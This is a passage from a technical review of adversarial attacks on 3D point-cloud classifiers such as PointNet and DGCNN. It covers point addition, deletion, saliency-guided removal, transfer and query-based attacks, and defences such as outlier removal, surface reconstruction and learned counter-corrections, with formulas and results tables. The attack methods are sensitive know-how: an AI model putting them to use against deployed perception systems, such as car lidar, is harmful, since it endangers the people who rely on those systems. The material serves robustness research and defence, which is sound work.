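The adding attack in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* copies randomly chosen points and uses the same switches as the paper's shifting attack to keep the number of added points low. It fooled PointNet on 89.0% of objects with an average of 38 added points and an average Hausdorff distance of 0.02. This looks much stronger than the result from Arya and colleagues, who reached 59.5% with 50 points within a distance of 0.05.

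The two results are hard to compare. An attack that averages 38 points can use few on easy objects and many on difficult ones, while an attack with a fixed limit cannot exceed it on any object. The scales also differ because *Minimal Adversarial Examples* fits objects into a unit cube rather than a ball of radius 1. If the cube's sides are 1 long, the same distance could be up to twice as large in the ball.

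### When the system resamples the cloud

Nearly all these results assume that the network reads every point in the altered cloud. PointNet's formula allows any number of points, but its software may not. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* had to modify the pooling and normalisation layers to accept clouds of different sizes. Many systems resample every cloud to a fixed number of points, which can discard some of the added points and some of the original ones.

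If the attacker controls the final cloud, a fixed size is only a minor obstacle. The attacker can delete non-critical original points, which does not change the output of the basic PointNet, and add the same number of new ones.

The attack may fail if the system resamples the cloud afterward. Suppose an attacker adds 88 points to a cloud of 1,024 and the system picks 1,024 of the 1,112 at random. On average it discards only 7 of the added points, along with 81 original ones. But the loss g leaves the altered cloud right on the boundary between two classes, so losing a few important points can move it back across.

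Zhou and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the system deletes 500 points at random. They used Xiang and colleagues' methods to generate the added points on a PointNet without the random deletion step.

| Addition | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered points, Hausdorff | 12.7% | 58.8% |
| Scattered points, Chamfer | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| Three clusters | 0.7% | 92.0% |
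| Three airplanes | 2.7% | 92.4% |

The clusters lost nearly all their effect, even though many of their points must have survived the deletion. If each cluster had 32 points, about 53 of the 96 added points would remain on average. This supports the idea that the attack relied on only a narrow lead for the target class. The objects in the last two rows were probably easier to classify than average, since accuracy on unaltered clouds was only 83.0% after the same deletion.

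Sticks were much less sensitive to point deletion. When Liu and colleagues deleted 200 random points, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 93.2% on PointNet and rose from 83.2% to 84.3% on DGCNN. The comparison is not exact, because they deleted fewer points and counted any wrong label as a success. But their attack also keeps raising the loss after the network's prediction has changed, which probably leaves a wider margin.

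The resampling method also matters. Farthest point sampling would almost certainly keep a stray point 0.42 from the object, because it drops points with close neighbours. Those could include additions near the surface, so it would tend to preserve the conspicuous additions and remove some of the subtle ones.

Generating a denser point cloud does little to defend against added points. Zhou and colleagues used a network called PU-Net to do this to the altered clouds, and accuracy under the Hausdorff version of the attack rose only from 12.7% to 17.6%.

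The protection from random deletion also depends on the attacker not expecting it. Zhou and colleagues trained a PointNet that randomly drops points just before max pooling, then computed the attack directly on that network. The Hausdorff version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

A system can get a guarantee by repeating random sampling many times. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many small random samples of the cloud and takes a majority vote. If few enough points are adversarial, most samples contain none of them, and the vote provably stays the same wherever the attacker places them. With samples of 16 points, the method guaranteed the correct label for 69.7% of ModelNet40 objects when an attacker could alter any 30 points. It estimates the vote from a limited number of samples, so a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *PointCert* (2023) offers guarantees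 without this uncertainty.

The more points an attack adds, the less such a vote can guarantee. If an attack adds 30 points to a cloud of 1,024, about 63% of random 16-point samples contain no added point. The Hausdorff attack adds 88, which leaves only about 26% of samples clean, too few for a majority. Smaller samples would be clean more often but would show the network less of the object.

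## Removing points

A removing attack deletes some points and leaves the rest where they are. The attacker has no distances to optimise and only has to choose which points to delete. The gradient does not directly help with that choice, because it describes how the loss changes when a point moves slightly, and a point cannot be partly deleted.

An attacker could instead delete one point, record the loss, put the point back and try the next. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this takes 1,024 runs of the network. But testing points one at a time can miss groups that matter together, because neighbouring points can substitute for each other. Testing every pair would take about 524,000 runs, and testing every set of 200 points is infeasible.

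### Moving points to the centre

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, moved points to the centre of the cloud instead of deleting them. They reasoned that the outer points carry the shape of an object, while a point at the centre adds almost no information about it, because every cloud has its centre in the same place. Moving a point to the centre should therefore have nearly the same effect as deleting it, and movement, unlike deletion, has a gradient. For the basic PointNet, the two are exactly equivalent if a point at the centre supplies none of the maxima.

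To test the idea, they deleted 100 points from each of several thousand clouds and, in a second copy of each cloud, moved the same points to the centre. PointNet gave both copies the same label more than 95% of the time. Naderi and Bajić mention an attack that moves important points towards the centre, which keeps the number of points fixed.

Zheng and colleagues derive a score for each point in spherical coordinates, which describe a position by its distance r from the centre and two angles. Only r changes when a point moves straight inwards. For the centre x_c they take the median of each coordinate, which a few outliers barely affect. If g_i is the ordinary gradient of the loss L at point x_i, the slope of the loss in the outward direction is

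∂L/∂r_i = g_i · (x_i − x_c) / r_i.

Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ therefore changes the loss by −δ · ∂L/∂r_i. They then rescale the distance with ρ = r^(−α), where α is a positive constant. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂ρ_i = −(1/α) · r_i^(1+α) · ∂L/∂r_i.

The factor 1/α is the same for all points and does not affect their ranking, which leaves the saliency score

s_i = −r_i^(1+α) · ∂L/∂r_i.

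A positive score means that moving the point inwards raises the loss, so the point supports the correct label, while a negative score means that the point is evidence against that label. In the basic PointNet, non-critical points score zero.

The experiments use α = 1, so the slope is multiplied by r². If the loss changed at a constant rate all the way to the centre, the total change would be −r · ∂L/∂r. The extra factor of r gives more weight to points far from the centre. For example, with a slope of −0.1, a point at a distance of 0.9 scores 0.081, while a point at 0.3 scores 0.009.

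### Delete five, then score again

The attack is greedy. It scores every point, deletes the five with the highest scores and repeats this on the remaining cloud, so deleting 200 points takes 40 rounds. Rescoring matters because deleting a point may make its neighbour more important.

The paper's pseudocode deletes the points with the lowest scores to attack the network, although the formula and the text both require deleting those with the highest. Zhou and colleagues repeat this error in their description of the attack. Code that followed the pseudocode would remove the points that count against the correct label.

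The next table shows the accuracy that Zheng and colleagues measured on ModelNet40 when they deleted up to 200 of the 1,024 points.

| Points deleted | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7% | 88–90% | 89–91% |
| Highest scores | 44.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Lowest scores | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% |

PointNet still classified more than 80% of objects correctly after losing 600 randomly chosen points, but almost none after losing 600 points selected by the attack.

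Naderi and colleagues ran the attack independently, deleting ten points per round. After 200 deletions, PointNet misclassified 67.0% of objects, PointNet++ 38.2%, DGCNN 43.5% and PointConv 35.9%. They report these as success rates, but the figures appear to include objects that the network misclassified before any deletion. Random deletion barely affected PointConv, whose error rate was 11.5% on complete clouds and 11.9% after 200 deletions. PointNet is the most fragile network in both studies, but the order of PointNet++ and DGCNN is reversed.

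### Choosing among the critical points

Zheng and colleagues also tried an attack based on critical points alone. It repeatedly deleted the points that supplied the most maxima and lowered PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%, compared with 44.3% for the attack using the saliency score. Counting maxima ignores how far each entry of the global feature would fall when a point is deleted and whether the correct class depends on that entry.

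Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, take both into account. When a critical point disappears, the second-largest value in its channel takes over, so they define the importance of point i as

I_i = Σ (∂f_y/∂u_j) · (u_j − v_j),

where the sum runs over the channels in which point i supplies the maximum u_j. The second-largest value is v_j, and f_y is the network's output for the correct class.

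In the earlier three-point cloud, with A at (0.9, 0.1), B at (0.2, 0.8) and C at (0.5, 0.5), deleting A lowers the first entry by 0.4 and deleting B lowers the second by 0.3. If the correct class's score has slopes of 1 and 2 for these entries, A's importance is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, so the attack deletes B. If the first slope were −1, deleting A would raise the correct class's score. This method uses the actual fall in each feature and doesn't need to move points to the centre, but it works only for networks with PointNet's single maximum.

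Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, looked for the smallest deletion that changes the label. Their search works as follows:

1. Find the critical points of the current cloud and rank them.
2. Go down the list and delete each point whose removal does not raise the probability of the correct class. Stop when the label changes.
3. Go through the deleted points and put back every one that can return without restoring the correct label.
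4. If there is time left, try again in a different order.

Step 1 doesn't require the network's parameters, because the attacker can usually tell whether a point is critical by deleting it and checking whether the output probabilities change. On objects from KITTI, this black-box version was exactly as effective as the white-box one, but took 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove that the search finds the smallest possible deletion if it tries every order. This is infeasible in practice because PointNet had about 450 to 500 critical points in clouds of 2,048, and even 450 points can be arranged in roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ orders. The ModelNet40 experiments limited the search to five seconds per object, so the deletions it found may be larger than necessary. Some were still tiny. For example, PointNet labelled a person in a winter coat as a plant after 32 of the 2,048 points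 were deleted.

The table gives PointNet's accuracy on 200 test objects from each dataset. On KITTI, the network only had to sort objects into cars, trucks and others.

| Share of points deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, random | 82.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| ModelNet40, search | 82.5% | 17.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| KITTI, random | 73.0% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| KITTI, search | 73.0% | 49.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

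The critical set contains roughly a quarter of the cloud's points, yet the network still recognised some objects after losing that many, because other points had become critical during the removal. PointNet was more robust on the KITTI objects, perhaps because with three classes there are only two possible wrong labels. VoxNet, the voxel-based network, was much less robust, and its accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 0% after the search had emptied at most 6.5% of the occupied voxels.

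### A comparison that probably does not measure deletion

Tang and colleagues compared several of these methods with SCP, their own sparse shifting attack from December 2025. The table shows the success rates they reported on ModelNet40, with the number of deleted points in brackets.

| Choice of points | PointNet | DGCNN | Point transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High saliency | 60.5% (200) | 46.2% (200) | 37.3% (200) |
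| Low saliency | 57.8% (200) | 43.1% (200) | 32.1% (200) |
| Random | 53.2% (413) | 40.2% (689) | 42.8% (427) |
| Critical | 21.7% (50) | 8.9% (86) | 12.8% (114) |

These rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because the methods removed very different numbers of points. Choosing critical points, which looks the weakest by these rates, deleted only an eighth as many points on PointNet as choosing at random.

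The second row is puzzling because deleting low-saliency points does almost as much damage as deleting high-saliency points. It should do no harm, and in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues it raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. It is also odd that removing 413 points at random supposedly fools PointNet on more than half the objects, since Zheng and colleagues could remove 600 and keep accuracy above 80%.

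The attacks behind these numbers probably shifted the chosen points rather than deleting them. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* had used the same baselines five years earlier. To compare them with its own attack, it kept each method's way of choosing points but shifted or added points instead of deleting them. Its shifting results for PointNet are close to those in the later table: 58.4% for high saliency, 56.0% for low saliency, 55.6% for 413 random points and 19.0% for 50 critical points. The numbers of random and critical points are the same in both papers, and Tang and colleagues repeat the earlier paper's figures for two other attacks exactly.

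The distances that Tang and colleagues list support the same inference. The Hausdorff distance on PointNet is 0.0025 for random, high-saliency and low-saliency points. High-saliency points tend to lie close together, so deleting them should leave larger holes than deleting random points, which should make the two-sided distance larger too. However, the paper describes these baselines as deletions, so this remains an inference.

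If it is right, it resolves the puzzle. An attacker who shifts a point can move it to where it supplies a new maximum, even if it had no influence before, so the initial choice of point matters less. The two papers also use "low" differently. *Minimal Adversarial Examples* uses it for points with a small gradient, whereas Zheng and colleagues' lowest scores are the most negative ones, which can belong to points with large gradients. The similarity of 60.5% and 57.8% then suggests that the score is a poor guide to which points to shift, but it is not evidence against using the score to choose which points to delete.

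Even in the original experiments, the lowest-scoring points matter, because they favour a wrong label. The unimportant points score close to zero. Zheng and colleagues compare removing the lowest-scoring points to denoising. This comparison is generous, because the loss in the formula depends on the correct label, so choosing the points requires knowing that label in advance. The rise to 91.4% comes from running the same attack in reverse, and a system classifying an unknown object could not obtain it this way.

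### Occlusion and thinning

Wicker and Kwiatkowska call their deletions "occlusion" and define the term as any subset of the cloud. Occlusion ordinarily means that an obstacle blocks the sensor's view and hides everything behind it, so it would not remove 32 selected points on a coat and leave their neighbours visible.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, measured the effect of missing points when there is no attacker. For their dataset, ModelNet40-C, they thinned out random clusters of points in some clouds and removed whole clusters in others. They also traced rays from five viewpoints to the original meshes and kept only the visible surface. In another version, they arranged the remaining points in lines like those of a lidar. The table gives error rates for networks trained on ordinary, complete clouds.

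| Change | PointNet | DGCNN | Average of six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Random clusters thinned | 11.6% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Random clusters removed | 12.0% | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Hidden surfaces missing | 52.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Hidden surfaces missing, lidar pattern | 54.9% | 81.0% | 71.6% |

Losing random points is mostly harmless, but showing the networks an object from only one side fools them about as often as deliberately deleting 200 points. A single view typically hides around half of the surface, so far more points are missing, and the training data contained no one-sided objects. A network that resists an attacker also doesn't necessarily resist ordinary occlusion. Zheng and colleagues found DGCNN the most robust of their three networks, but it gets four objects in five wrong with the lidar pattern.

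### Which parts of a shape matter

The points that the saliency attack deletes form clusters, and a cluster is often a recognisable part, such as the base of a lamp. Naderi and colleagues found these points on the tail, wings and tips of an aeroplane, the legs and seat edges of a chair, and the tip and sides of a cone. The 100 highest-scoring points on the aeroplane were in similar regions for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN.

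Some of this pattern comes from the formula, because the factor r² gives higher scores to points far from the centre, so distance from the centre helps to predict the score. But extremities and edges do seem to affect the networks' predictions. When Naderi and colleagues deleted the 200 points that their geometric predictor ranked highest, DGCNN's error rate rose to 35.1%, compared with 11.3% for random points and 43.5% for the full attack.

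For PointNet at least, the location of a hole seems to matter more than its unfamiliar appearance. When random clusters of points were missing in ModelNet40-C, the network's error rate rose by less than three percentage points.

People rely on some of the same parts to recognize objects. Zheng and colleagues note that human viewers also took several of the altered clouds for other objects. In those cases, deleting points arguably changed the correct label, so the network's answer was not a mistake. Zheng and colleagues did not count these cases, so PointNet may have made fewer real errors than its 44.3% accuracy implies.

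## Attacks on unknown models and cleaned inputs

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the network's parameters and that the network receives the altered cloud unchanged. An outsider attacking a real product usually has neither advantage. Without the parameters, the attacker can compute the change on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the unknown one, or query the unknown network and learn from its outputs. The system may also clean each cloud before classifying it, for example by deleting stray points.

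### Why the first attacks hardly transferred

An attack transfers if a change computed on one network, the source, also fools another, the target. Xiang and colleagues gave four other networks the adversarial clouds they had computed on PointNet. Two of the four were also PointNets, one trained on augmented data and one trained from different random initial weights. The clouds rarely produced the class the attack had aimed for, so the researchers counted any wrong label as a success.

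| Attack computed on PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, augmented data | PointNet, new initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Added points, Chamfer | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three airplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

Judging by the last column, the low rates may have a simpler cause than the special properties of 3D networks that Xiang and colleagues suggested. The shifted points fooled a second PointNet, with the same design as the first, only 5.5% of the time. The attack leaves each cloud right on the first network's boundary between two classes, and that boundary is in a slightly different place in a second network, even one of the same design. Clusters, which are much larger changes, fooled the other PointNets on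 nearly half of the objects. They did far worse on PointNet++ and DGCNN, so the design matters as well.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer between PointNet and PointNet++ on their 16 easily distinguished classes. Of the one-step attack's clouds that fooled PointNet, 30.6% also fooled PointNet++, compared with only 14.7% for the ten-step attack. In the other direction, the rates were 29.3% and 10.0%. They adopt the usual explanation that extra steps fit the change too closely to the source network.

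These percentages count only the clouds that fooled PointNet, the source network. The one-step attack fooled PointNet on 39.8% of objects and the ten-step attack on 74.2%, so they fooled both networks on about 12% and 11% of all objects, respectively. The one-step attack probably succeeds mainly on objects that are easy to misclassify anyway, which would explain at least part of the gap in transfer rates without any overfitting.

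### Changes designed to transfer

Later attacks look for changes that depend less on the details of the source network. AdvPC, the attack by Hamdi and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and then rebuilds the cloud from it. The attack has to fool the source network twice, once with the altered cloud P′ and once with the rebuilt version G(P′). In outline, it raises

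J(f(P′), y) + J(f(G(P′)), y).

The autoencoder tends to lose fine detail when it rebuilds a point cloud, so a change that survives is more likely to affect the overall shape, which other networks also respond to.

AOF is meant to do the same by altering the low-frequency part of the cloud. PF-Attack (2023) randomly splits the change into smaller changes and includes them in the optimisation. A change that works only when every point has moved by exactly the right amount would do badly in this optimisation.

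Ji and colleagues compared eleven attacks under the same limits. They computed every attack on one PointNet and tested it on eight networks, including a PointNet with different training settings. Attacks that shift points could change each coordinate by at most 0.16. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight networks under some of the attacks, without any defence.

| Attack | Average accuracy |
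|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| Shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues | 87.8% |
| AdvPC | 80.0% |
| 100 added points | 79.9% |
| 200 removed points | 70.7% |
| AOF | 62.9% |
| SI-Adv | 35.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 21.9% |

AdvPC and AOF transferred better than the 2018 attack, but projected gradient descent, which includes nothing to encourage transfer, beat them both by a wide margin. The most likely reason is that it made larger changes. All the shifting attacks had the same limit, but an attack that minimises its change stays well below it, while projected gradient descent keeps changing the points until it reaches the limit. Ji and colleagues also noticed that several of the least visible attacks transferred poorly.

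### Damaging features that networks share

To develop the Critical Feature Guidance attack (CFG), Pang and colleagues scored each object's points by importance on several networks. The 200 highest-scoring points lay in similar places for every network, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. They concluded that different networks rely on corresponding internal features, and that an attack should damage those features instead of attacking only the networks' final scores.

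CFG feeds the cloud into the source network and records the feature values A at one of its middle layers. It then computes a gradient G, which shows how strongly each feature influences the decision, and moves the points to minimise

−J(f(P′), y) + 0.8 · Σ G · A(P′) + 10 · Chamfer distance,

within an L∞ limit. Suppose two features have the values 2 and 3, and gradients of 0.5 and 0.1. Lowering the first feature by 1 reduces the middle term's sum by 0.5, but lowering the second by 1 reduces it by only 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the first.

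On DGCNN, the second of four convolutional layers gave the best transfer. Pang and colleagues explain that the first layer has not formed useful features, while the later ones have become specific to the source network. The attack takes 200 steps, or about four seconds, per object. After each step it keeps only the part of the movement perpendicular to the surface, which is the part that SI-Adv removes.

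The feature term accounts for most of the success. With PointNet as the source and a limit of 0.18, CFG fooled one version of PointNet++ 72.6% of the time and DGCNN 39.3%. Without the feature term, the rates were 11.6% and 2.4%. It is less clear how the term does this, because it may also make the attack move points farther. Pang and colleagues compare distances with and without the Chamfer term, but not with and without the feature term.

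The next table gives the average transfer rates on ModelNet40 at the two usual budgets, which are large compared with the gaps between points.

| Attack | Budget 0.18 | Budget 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| AdvPC | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| PF-Attack | 40.2% | 46.8% |
| CFG | 53.1% | 63.6% |

The 2018 attack gains almost nothing from the larger budget, presumably because the smaller one did not constrain it. The comparison is therefore partly between small and large changes. A control that moved points at random by the same distances as CFG would help separate the effect of the size of the changes from the effect of the method.

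The averages also hide large differences between targets, which appear when CFG's results are grouped by target. The averages cover twelve pairs of source and target, formed from PointNet, DGCNN and two versions of PointNet++. Half of the pairs target a version of PointNet++, and in two of those the source is the other version.

| Target of CFG | Budget 0.18 | Budget 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ (both versions) | 78.3% | 86.7% |
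| DGCNN | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| PointNet | 21.7% | 37.8% |

AdvPC did better than CFG in one case. At the smaller budget, its attacks transferred from one version of PointNet++ to DGCNN 39.6% of the time, compared with 25.3% for CFG.

Pang and colleagues also tested adversarial clouds computed on PointNet against six other networks, most of them newer. PCT and Point Transformer use attention, PointConv and PointCNN adapt convolutions to points, and CurveNet follows curves across the object. Point-PN adds simple trained layers to a network that otherwise has no learned parameters.

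| Target | Xiang and colleagues, 0.18 | PF-Attack, 0.18 | CFG, 0.18 | CFG, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointConv | 0.8% | 50.3% | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| Point Transformer | 0.2% | 49.9% | 65.6% | 84.7% |
| Point-PN | 1.2% | 26.1% | 42.5% | 61.5% |
| PointCNN | 1.0% | 29.5% | 32.7% | 43.4% |
| PCT | 0% | 23.4% | 30.4% | 48.6% |
| CurveNet | 1.8% | 22.7% | 29.2% | 47.5% |

The type of network does not predict the result well, since one of the two transformers is fooled twice as often as the other at a budget of 0.18. On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, CFG's success rate against PCT rose to 63.6% at the same budget. Pang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on real scans to the target networks, which make more mistakes on them.

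An attacker can also use several source networks at once. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) averaged the gradients of multiple networks at each step and added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. This reduced PointNet's accuracy to 2.4% and CurveNet's to 60.8%. But a white-box attack in the same experiments only reduced PointNet's accuracy to 11.4%, and a true transfer attack should not normally outperform a white-box one. Either the target was among the sources or the two attacks had different limits, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on unknown models.

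### Attacks that query the model

If the attacker can submit clouds and read the scores, no source network is necessary. The attacker can estimate the gradient by moving one coordinate a small distance h in each direction and comparing the losses:

slope ≈ [ J(P + h·e) − J(P − h·e) ] / 2h,

where e picks out the coordinate. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so one complete gradient takes 6,144 queries. A ten-step attack would take about 61,000 queries, and a 200-step attack 1.2 million.

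Moving all the points at once in a random direction takes only two queries and gives the slope in that direction. With 50 random directions per step, a ten-step attack takes 1,000 queries, but the estimates are rough because 50 directions cover little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

Searching a smaller space helps more. The query-based version of SI-Adv uses a map of the most sensitive points to choose which ones to move. Rotation attacks search an even smaller space of only three angles, so Zhao and colleagues' attack could work with at most ten queries per object, though the change is very visible.

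Some systems return only a label. Moving points slightly usually doesn't change the label, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. 3DHacker, from 2023, is designed for this case. It works with point clouds at the boundary between two labels, where a small movement does change the label.

Whether an attacker can make thousands of queries depends on the system. A website that classifies uploaded 3D models may allow it until someone notices the traffic. The network in another person's car does not expose its scores, but an attacker could buy the same car or detector and experiment on it. LiDAttack, which searches for ways to fool lidar object detectors, is a query-based attack.

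### Deleting suspicious points

The simplest way to clean a cloud is to discard some of its points at random, often 500, and classify the rest. As the results on added points showed, this can undo an attack that leaves the cloud close to a class boundary. It can also reduce accuracy on unaltered objects. In the experiments in *APC*, random sampling lowered DGCNN's accuracy on unaltered ModelNet40 objects from 90.1% to 79.3%.

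Statistical outlier removal chooses the points more carefully. For each point i it computes d_i, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

d_i > mean(d) + α · std(d),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the whole cloud. Liu and colleagues used k = 10 and α = 1, while Ji and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the second setting would delete about 14% of the points in an unaltered cloud. Outlier removal is therefore also a mild form of thinning.

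Liu and colleagues compared this filter with one that deletes the 100 points with the largest gradients. They reasoned that an attack tends to leave its points in influential positions. The table gives PointNet's error rates on the 16 classes, counting only objects it classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | No cleaning | Outliers deleted | Points with large gradients deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
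| Ten steps, normalised over the cloud | 74.2% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Ten steps, normalised for each point | 64.5% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| A few points moved by 0.5 per coordinate | 40.9% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| None | 0% | 2.6% | 0.7% |

The filter works best against the attack that leaves the most obvious outliers and worst against the attack that moves every point the same distance at each step.

One weakness of statistical outlier removal is that stray points raise its threshold by increasing the standard deviation of neighbour distances. Suppose the average neighbour distance in a cloud is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.01. At α = 1.1, the threshold is 0.05 + 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.061. If an attacker replaces 24 of 1,024 points with strays at a neighbour distance of 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.081. The filter still removes the strays, but it now keeps a point at 0.07 that it would have removed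 before.

The other weakness is that the filter can miss added points that are close together. With k = 2, three such points have small neighbour distances even if no other points are nearby, so a compact cluster should mostly pass the filter. In the *APC* experiments, however, outlier removal raised PointNet's accuracy under the cluster attack from 0.2% to 84.3%. Random sampling raised it to 74.7%, so the attack probably again succeeded by such a narrow margin that losing a few points of any kind was enough to restore the correct label.

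The filter helps much less against attacks that transfer well. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, it raised the average accuracy of the eight networks from 62.9% to 71.0% under AOF, but only from 21.9% to 25.2% under projected gradient descent. When the attacker had removed points, the filter deleted still more and lowered the average from 70.7% to 67.2%.

Real scans are harder to clean as well. Alonso and colleagues ran the same attacks and filter on ModelNet40 and on the most difficult version of ScanObjectNN. The table shows PointNet's accuracy.

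| Attack | ModelNet40 | After outlier removal | ScanObjectNN | After outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 89.9% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| 100 added points | 11.6% | 81.3% | 0.8% | 40.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ limit | 11.4% | 42.9% | 1.5% | 14.8% |

A real scan already has uneven spacing, holes and stray background, so unusual spacing is a poorer sign of an attack.

### Rebuilding the surface

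Deleting outliers leaves gaps and does not correct points that have moved only slightly. After removing outliers, DUP-Net uses the upsampling network PU-Net to fill in the surface with new points.

IF-Defense reconstructs the object's surface. A network trained on clean objects takes in the point cloud and estimates whether any given position in space lies inside the object. The boundary between inside and outside is the reconstructed surface. IF-Defense then moves the points step by step to fit this surface, which takes 3.2 seconds per object, compared with 0.3 seconds for DUP-Net.

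*APC* compares these methods on eleven white-box attacks, all computed on the classifier. "Attacked" is the average accuracy on ModelNet40 across the eleven attacks, and the last row is the paper's own method.

| Cleaning | PointNet, clean | PointNet, attacked | DGCNN, clean | DGCNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 6.0% | 90.1% | 14.6% |
| Random sampling | 86.1% | 55.7% | 79.3% | 54.3% |
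| Outlier removal | 86.3% | 65.8% | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 72.3% | 54.2% | 42.2% |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 80.6% | 86.9% | 81.4% |
| APC | 86.6% | 84.7% | 87.4% | 83.4% |

DUP-Net helps PointNet but severely lowers DGCNN's accuracy, even without an attack. The points that DUP-Net adds are probably the cause. DGCNN computes its features from a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and in a denser cloud those neighbours cover a smaller patch than they did in training.

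IF-Defense does well on both networks here, but on ScanObjectNN it reduced PointNet's accuracy on unaltered scans from 80.4% to 43.3% and DGCNN's from 87.4% to 53.2%. A surface network trained on complete, clean shapes has little basis for reconstructing an object that the camera captured only in part.

### Removing the change as noise

Diffusion models can also restore a cloud. They learn to take noisy copies of clean examples and remove the noise in many small steps. To clean a suspicious cloud, the defender first adds noise to mask the attacker's precise changes, then uses the model to remove both the noise and the changes. Too little noise leaves the attack intact and too much destroys the shape, so Ada3Diff, a method from 2023, estimates how distorted the cloud is before choosing the amount.

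PWAVEP, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, needs no training. It relies on their argument, discussed earlier, that unobtrusive attacks favour high frequencies. An ordinary frequency pattern extends over the whole object, so removing it would alter clean regions too. PWAVEP uses wavelets instead, which are patterns concentrated around one point. It cleans a cloud in four steps:

1. Link neighbouring points and compute the wavelet coefficients, which measure how much of each pattern is present around each point.
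2. Score each point by how strongly its high-frequency coefficients affect the classifier's loss, and by how unusual its spacing is.
3. For the points ranked between the top 1% and the top 10%, set the most influential high-frequency coefficient to zero and rebuild the cloud.
4. Delete the top 1%.

The defender doesn't know the correct label, so the loss in step 2 uses the label that the classifier currently predicts. If the defender also has no access to gradients, PWAVEP can estimate them from queries. Estimating them lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by up to 19 points on PointNet++.

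The table averages the accuracies that Li and colleagues report on ModelNet40 for five shifting attacks: Eidos, GeoA3, GSDA, HiT-ADV and SI-Adv. The low-pass filter is a simple baseline that removes all frequencies above a cutoff across the whole object.

| Cleaning | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Outlier removal | 66.0% | 73.4% | 65.4% |
| Ada3Diff | 63.9% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
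| Low-pass filter | 71.9% | 79.9% | 76.5% |
| PWAVEP | 76.6% | 85.9% | 79.1% |

PWAVEP lowers accuracy on unaltered objects by about one percentage point. The paper's headline figure, an increase from near 0% to 97%, comes from ShapeNet, another collection of CAD models. On ModelNet40, the highest figure in the paper's main comparison is 89.8%.

Ada3Diff performs inconsistently in this comparison. On PointNet, it restored accuracy to 82.2% against Eidos but only 51.1% against SI-Adv. Li and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not available, so some of the weakness may come from their implementation.

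The low-pass filter's good result supports the idea that these five attacks put much of their effect into high frequencies, but it doesn't show that every attack must. AOF, which is not among the five, attacks low frequencies.

APC, short for Adversarial Point Counterattack, learns the correction from examples. It is a small network with 0.2 million parameters that looks at each point's neighbourhood and at the whole shape, then outputs a counter-movement C for every point. The classifier receives

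P″ = P′ + C(P′).

APC was trained on pairs of clean clouds and attacked versions of them. Training rewarded it for moving the points back towards the clean cloud, restoring the clean cloud's global feature, and making the classifier's answer correct. The attacked versions came from three attacks: the one by Tsai and colleagues that penalises stray points, HiT-ADV, and the removal of high-saliency points. APC cleans a cloud in 0.002 seconds, not counting the outlier removal done beforehand.

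Training on several kinds of attack is important. Versions trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. The full version, trained on three attacks, averaged 85.3% on PointNet against the eight it had not seen, so it generalises beyond its training attacks.

An APC also protects classifiers it was not trained with, though less consistently. An APC trained with PointNet brought DGCNN's accuracy to 81.5% under attacks computed on DGCNN. One trained with DGCNN brought PointNet's to 77.2%, which is lower than with IF-Defense. On ScanObjectNN, where IF-Defense fails, an APC trained for each network kept accuracy at 76.1% for PointNet and 81.9% for DGCNN.

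### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

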